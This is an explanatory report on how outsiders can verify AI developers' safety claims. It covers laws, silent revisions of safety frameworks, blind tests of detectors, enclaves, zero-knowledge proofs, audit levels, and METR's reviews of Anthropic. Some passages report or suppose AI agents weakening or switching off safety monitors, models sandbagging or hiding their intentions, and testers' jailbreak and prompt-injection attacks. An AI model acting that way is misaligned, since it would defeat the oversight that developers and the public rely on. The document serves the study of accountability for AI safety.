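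Some developers' frameworks contain a clause that lets them consider releasing a less safe model if their competitors do so first. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the AI Office told the code's signatories in July that a developer could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence.

| Law | What it covers | Who can act against a developer | Highest penalty |
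|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | Marks and public checkers for images, video and sound | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels | Usually $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act | Marks and detection, including for text | Market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 | Frameworks, reports and claims about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
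| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety protocols and incident reports | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Safety frameworks and reports on models | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Promises that change quietly

When outsiders cannot inspect a safeguard, they may only be able to hold a developer to the promises in its safety framework. But developers write their own frameworks and can revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change a promise without pointing out the change.

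Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, how strong a commitment was, when it applied or who had to carry it out. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's explanation would learn of it.

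Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's explanation reveals | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The topic, but not the direction or substance of the change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The share of silent changes is therefore 30% if mentioning the topic is enough to keep a change from counting as silent, and 64% if the developer must also tell readers what happened to the promise. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for them. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the 64% figure to about 71%.

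About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter count, explanations of revisions left out 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for dangerously fast AI research, while saying in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

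Anyone can find silent changes by comparing two published versions, and a marked-up copy makes this easy. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 changes were silent by the stricter count. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, so readers might not have known there was anything to compare.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the initial coding and the checks on it, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The coding also covered promises by Anthropic, the company that made the models. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether the developer had announced it. The stricter figure also falls from 64% to 49% if each section of a framework counts once. That is still about half, so the finding that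 silent changes are common looks solid.

Current laws do little to prevent silent changes. When a developer makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The EU code for general-purpose models requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer could meet either requirement with a general remark that it had made its safeguards more flexible. By the stricter count, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% were silent in the five revisions after. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but there is no sign in them that the law has helped.

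Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to their promises and say whether it makes them stronger or weaker. This would take developers very little effort, since they know what they changed and ordinary software can produce a marked-up copy. It would also protect auditors, who might otherwise test a developer against its current promises without realising that the earlier ones were stronger.

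### Failures that stay hidden

A safeguard can stop working without the developer noticing or mentioning it, even if the developer's promises stay the same. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's framework, which describes how its safeguards should work.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent switched off a monitor just to finish a routine job, the developer could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers involved no deceptive model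 and no known harm, so Anthropic probably did not have to report it as an incident.

Even when a developer files a report, the public will see only anonymised and combined information in yearly summaries that begin in 2027. The summaries will show roughly how many incidents happened, but not which developer's safeguard failed.

Employees may know about a failure that their company has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act, including a false statement about a safeguard. But it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered that a setting had turned off the classifiers on a contractor platform might not qualify, though other California laws could protect them.

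Whistleblowers can report only what somebody has noticed. An outside examiner might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers sooner than the company did. California passed laws in September 2026 to recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems and to set up a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

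## How outsiders could check a tool without having it

An outside examiner of a private safety tool has to establish four things:

- that the tool exists
- that it performs as claimed
- that the version tested is the version in use
- that it covers the traffic the developer says it covers

A tool can pass on one of these and fail on another. The 183 people who attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before launch were testing a prototype that customers never got. *Review of the CB risk determination* raises a milder form of this problem. For several kinds of risk, Anthropic gave outside reviewers a version of Mythos 5.1 that was only "similar to" the final one. The biological-weapons classifiers may have worked very well, but they were switched off on the contractor platforms.

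### A blind test of a secret detector

Suppose a developer says that its text detector wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of human writing, but won't let anyone else run it. An auditor can still test the claim:

1. The developer puts the detector's code, key and threshold into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's cryptographic hash. This is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. In practice, nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash.
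2. The auditor gathers human texts and watermarked texts, shuffles them, and publishes a hash of the answer sheet.
3. The developer runs the detector on the texts and publishes the verdicts.
4. The auditor reveals the answer sheet, and anyone can count the errors.

The developer cannot change a verdict after seeing the answers, and the auditor cannot relabel a text after seeing the verdicts.

The auditor should generate the watermarked texts through ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could supply texts with an unusually strong mark. The human texts should be unpublished, because the developer might recognise published ones. A dishonest developer could also search its own chat logs for the watermarked texts, so the test is safer on a computer that cannot access those logs.

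The number of human-written texts in the test determines how low a false positive rate it can support. If the detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n human texts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the detector makes no errors on n texts, the test therefore supports a rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no errors, and a claimed rate of 1% takes about 300.

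Demanding no errors at all is hard on honest developers. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, would fail the test of 3,000 texts more often than not. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer to good detectors and slightly stricter with bad ones:

| True false positive rate | Chance of no errors in 3,000 texts | Chance of at most four errors in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
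| 0.01% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

OpenAI's target is for textGrain to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, so an auditor should expect errors and count them. A detector that meets the target would flag about 100 of 10,000 human texts, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 20. If OpenAI had drawn one of the unlucky keys that flag 2%, the count would be about 200.

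The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, and 3,000 essays by 30 authors are not. It also applies only to the kind of writing tested, so an auditor who used only school essays would not learn how the tool handles computer code with recurring licence notices.

A blind test gives good evidence that a detector exists and performs as claimed, but the hash alone does not prove that the committed file produced the verdicts. The developer might have used a better detector that is too slow for everyday service. To rule this out, an auditor bound to secrecy could later open the file, confirm its hash and rerun a few hundred of the texts. Comparing that hash with the hash of the detector in service would also show whether the versions match. The test can also partly check coverage if the auditor generates texts on every ChatGPT plan and in several EU countries and looks for any that carry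 no mark.

### Secrets on both sides

The auditor in a blind test also has a reason to keep its texts private, because a developer that keeps copies can tune the next version of its detector to them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Developers want to protect a model's weights, training methods and safeguards, while evaluators want to protect their questions and scoring methods.

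Most proposals protect only the developer. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can record them. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

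Some Volkswagen cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other clues, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software to cheat on a test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

Keeping a test secret from the developer can also make the test worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing their tests, although evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

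They also suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design. Evaluators could then state which version they had tested, and customers could see whether they were using the same one. This would take little effort, but a developer could put the same number on two different versions, so someone would still have to check that each number refers to only one version.

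### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps a program and its data encrypted, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change them. The chip also signs the hash of the program it has loaded. In a blind test, the developer would load the detector, the auditor would load the texts, and only the verdicts would come out. The signed hash would show that the detector was the one the developer had committed to, and the developer could not look up the texts in its own logs.

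The technology works on a small scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. An earlier demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues examined could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

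Enclaves also require trust in the chip's maker and in whoever physically controls the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by tampering with the hardware. A sceptical auditor would therefore want the test to run in a data centre that the developer does not control.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. The developer could run the detector on its own machines and attach a proof to each verdict. Anyone could then confirm that the verdict came from the file with the published hash.

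To make the proof, the developer breaks the calculation into many tiny steps, such as single multiplications, and commits to an encoded record of them all. The encoding spreads any false step across the whole record, so a checker who looks at a few random places will almost certainly notice it. Added randomness keeps those places from revealing anything about the program.

The drawback is the computing needed to produce the proof. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving a classifier's verdicts on 3,000 texts would take about 750 hours on one machine, or less than eight hours on 100 machines. That is feasible for an audit, but not for every live conversation. Newer methods are probably faster, though the largest models are far bigger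 than the one in that test.

A watermark detector should be a much easier case, because it only computes some hashes and adds up a score for each passage. OpenAI could probably prove textGrain's verdicts with a small fraction of the computation needed to prove a language model's.

A zero-knowledge proof does not show that the program works well, so it has to accompany a blind test. It also does not usually protect the auditor's test from the developer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the zero-knowledge audits proposed by early 2025 all let the developer see the whole test, and nobody had yet found a cryptographic way to prove that a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.

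If a developer attached a proof or an enclave's signed hash to every live verdict, outsiders would know that the tested version was the one in use. They would still learn nothing about conversations that never reached the tool.

### Four levels of audit

A third-party audit can cover the company that runs a tool as well as the tool itself. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

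| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the audit can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on and off; some internal documents; a few weeks or months | There are no glaring faults in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews; several months at least | The company's own tests are reproducible, and the audited model matches the one in use | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
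| 3, high | Everything, including live monitoring and records of computing use; several years | There are no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections and several separate teams; continuous | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

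Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

At level 2, auditors begin to check routinely that the tested version is the one in use. One way to check is to put the same questions to the audited model and the public one many times and compare the patterns in their answers. The match may not last, because a developer can adjust a filter's threshold or replace a classifier without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them change.

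A level 2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.2% of that revenue, but a small company would find the cost much harder to bear. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit if developers adopted it. Their account of what each level misses is still useful because it gives customers reason to ask what a cheap audit covered.

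If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would apply Milgrom's argument about silence to a case where the auditor knows exactly what the developer has withheld.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can find serious weaknesses without private access. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because the model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked them.

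*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review based on public documents. The six reviewers had experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end.

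The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case or specify whether the assessed system included tools, memory and safeguards. DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. Anyone checking a private safeguard would first have to settle the same questions about version and coverage.

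The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. One of their two main examples is a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 though nobody was hiding anything. The other, a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

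They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. For one thing, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers have to withhold some evidence. They advise a developer to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Anthropic could do this for its text detector, whose error rates it has not published. It could disclose how many texts it tested the detector on, which of its public claims depend on the results, and who outside the company has seen them.

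### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more access to Anthropic than Barrett's team had to DeepMind. Its reviews cover sabotage risk, the danger that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's argument that this risk is low depends partly on monitors and tests that the public cannot run.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report and a list of assumptions that METR had Anthropic confirm or deny. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers,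 but had completed only one by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though it thought part of one passage could have been published. It also found two imprecise labels, one of which marked a passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

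METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it criticised much of the evidence. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but five of them had first answered that it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic also told METR privately that one published test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability, which readers of the original report could not have known.

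These are mainly reviews of documents and answers, so they test a developer's reasoning better than they test its tools. Hands-on work can find different faults. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Giving reviewers more access has not always let the public see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so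 readers know where they still have to trust METR.

### Traffic that never reaches the tool

Coverage is the hardest of the four things to verify. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A random 10% of sessions would have an 88% chance of including at least one of 20 bad sessions, but a 90% chance of missing a single act of sabotage.

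An auditor could check coverage by sending test messages through ordinary accounts at random times, then asking the developer which ones its monitor had processed. If the monitor processed all of 300 messages spread randomly over the traffic, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of that traffic.

This would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers unless the auditor had known about the contractor platforms. Sampling the logs would also have missed it, because logging was off on those platforms. An auditor with records of computing use might have noticed that the models had done more work than the logs showed. Auditors get full access to those records only at level 3, and a level 2 audit would have caught the gap only if the auditor had happened to sample the contractor platforms. A simpler precaution is to have staff list every way to access a model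 and test each one.

### Public challenges and government testing

A public challenge with rewards lets people the developer did not choose attack a safeguard, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The challenge shows that the safeguard exists, and a successful attack proves that it has a weakness. If nobody succeeds, the safeguard may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to attract the best attackers. A criminal who can sell a working jailbreak for more than the prize has no reason to enter. A challenge on a special website also does not show whether customers get the same version of the safeguard.

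Most challenges reward people for getting past a safeguard and don't test for false alarms. A developer could instead pay people whose own unpublished writing its detector wrongly flags. This would attract the writers it wrongly flags most often, and if entries per person were limited, it would reveal little to people trying to evade the detector. The entries would not be a representative sample, so the results could expose faults but not measure the error rate.

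Governments can test tools that companies keep from the public. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks, ways of hiding requests in ciphers, and attacks that planted instructions in the material a model reads. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. But the governments had only the access the companies chose to give, and the public generally learns only what one side or the other decides to publish about the tests.

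| Method | Tool exists | Performs as claimed | Tested version is in use | Covers the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test with a published hash | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of text tested | Only if someone compares the files | Partly, for watermarks |
| Blind test in a secure enclave | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of text tested | If the live tool also runs in an enclave | No |
| Blind test with zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of text tested | If live verdicts also carry proofs | No |
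| Review of public documents | No | Finds weak arguments | No | Finds vague claims |
| METR's reviews of private documents | Mostly, from the company's evidence | Partly | Rarely | Partly, from the company's answers |
| Level 1 audit | Yes | Finds glaring faults | Not reliably | No |
| Level 2 audit | Yes | Yes, in the areas sampled | Yes | In the areas sampled |
| Level 3 or 4 audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, continuously | Mostly at level 3, almost fully at level 4 |
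| Public challenge | Yes | Finds weaknesses | Only if held on the live product | No |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes, if testers have enough time | Only if testers check | Rarely |

### Auditors whom the developer pays or chooses

A developer that pays or picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one and drop a strict one, and auditors who want more work know this. The objection will soon matter more. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

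METR's record shows that a reviewer can depend on a developer for access and still disagree with it. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR, and in October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A developer less willing to accept criticism could have ended the arrangement.

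Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Its partnership with Accenture is in tension with that standard. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation.

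OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls them good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Some people also want evaluators to be independent of more than the developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

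Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers could not shop around for easier ones. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. An oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

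Disclosing financial ties is the easiest of these remedies, but it leaves the auditor dependent on the client. Changing who selects the auditor would do more to make the auditor independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, could make that choice. The trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not requested one for the August report, according to The Next Web.

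Good evidence from another industry supports changing both who selects auditors and who pays them. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

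AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator or an accreditation body assigning the auditors. Random assignment would achieve less while only a few organisations can do the audits. Detectors would be easy to recheck, though, because a second auditor could repeat a blind test with 3,000 new texts and see whether the error rate was similar.
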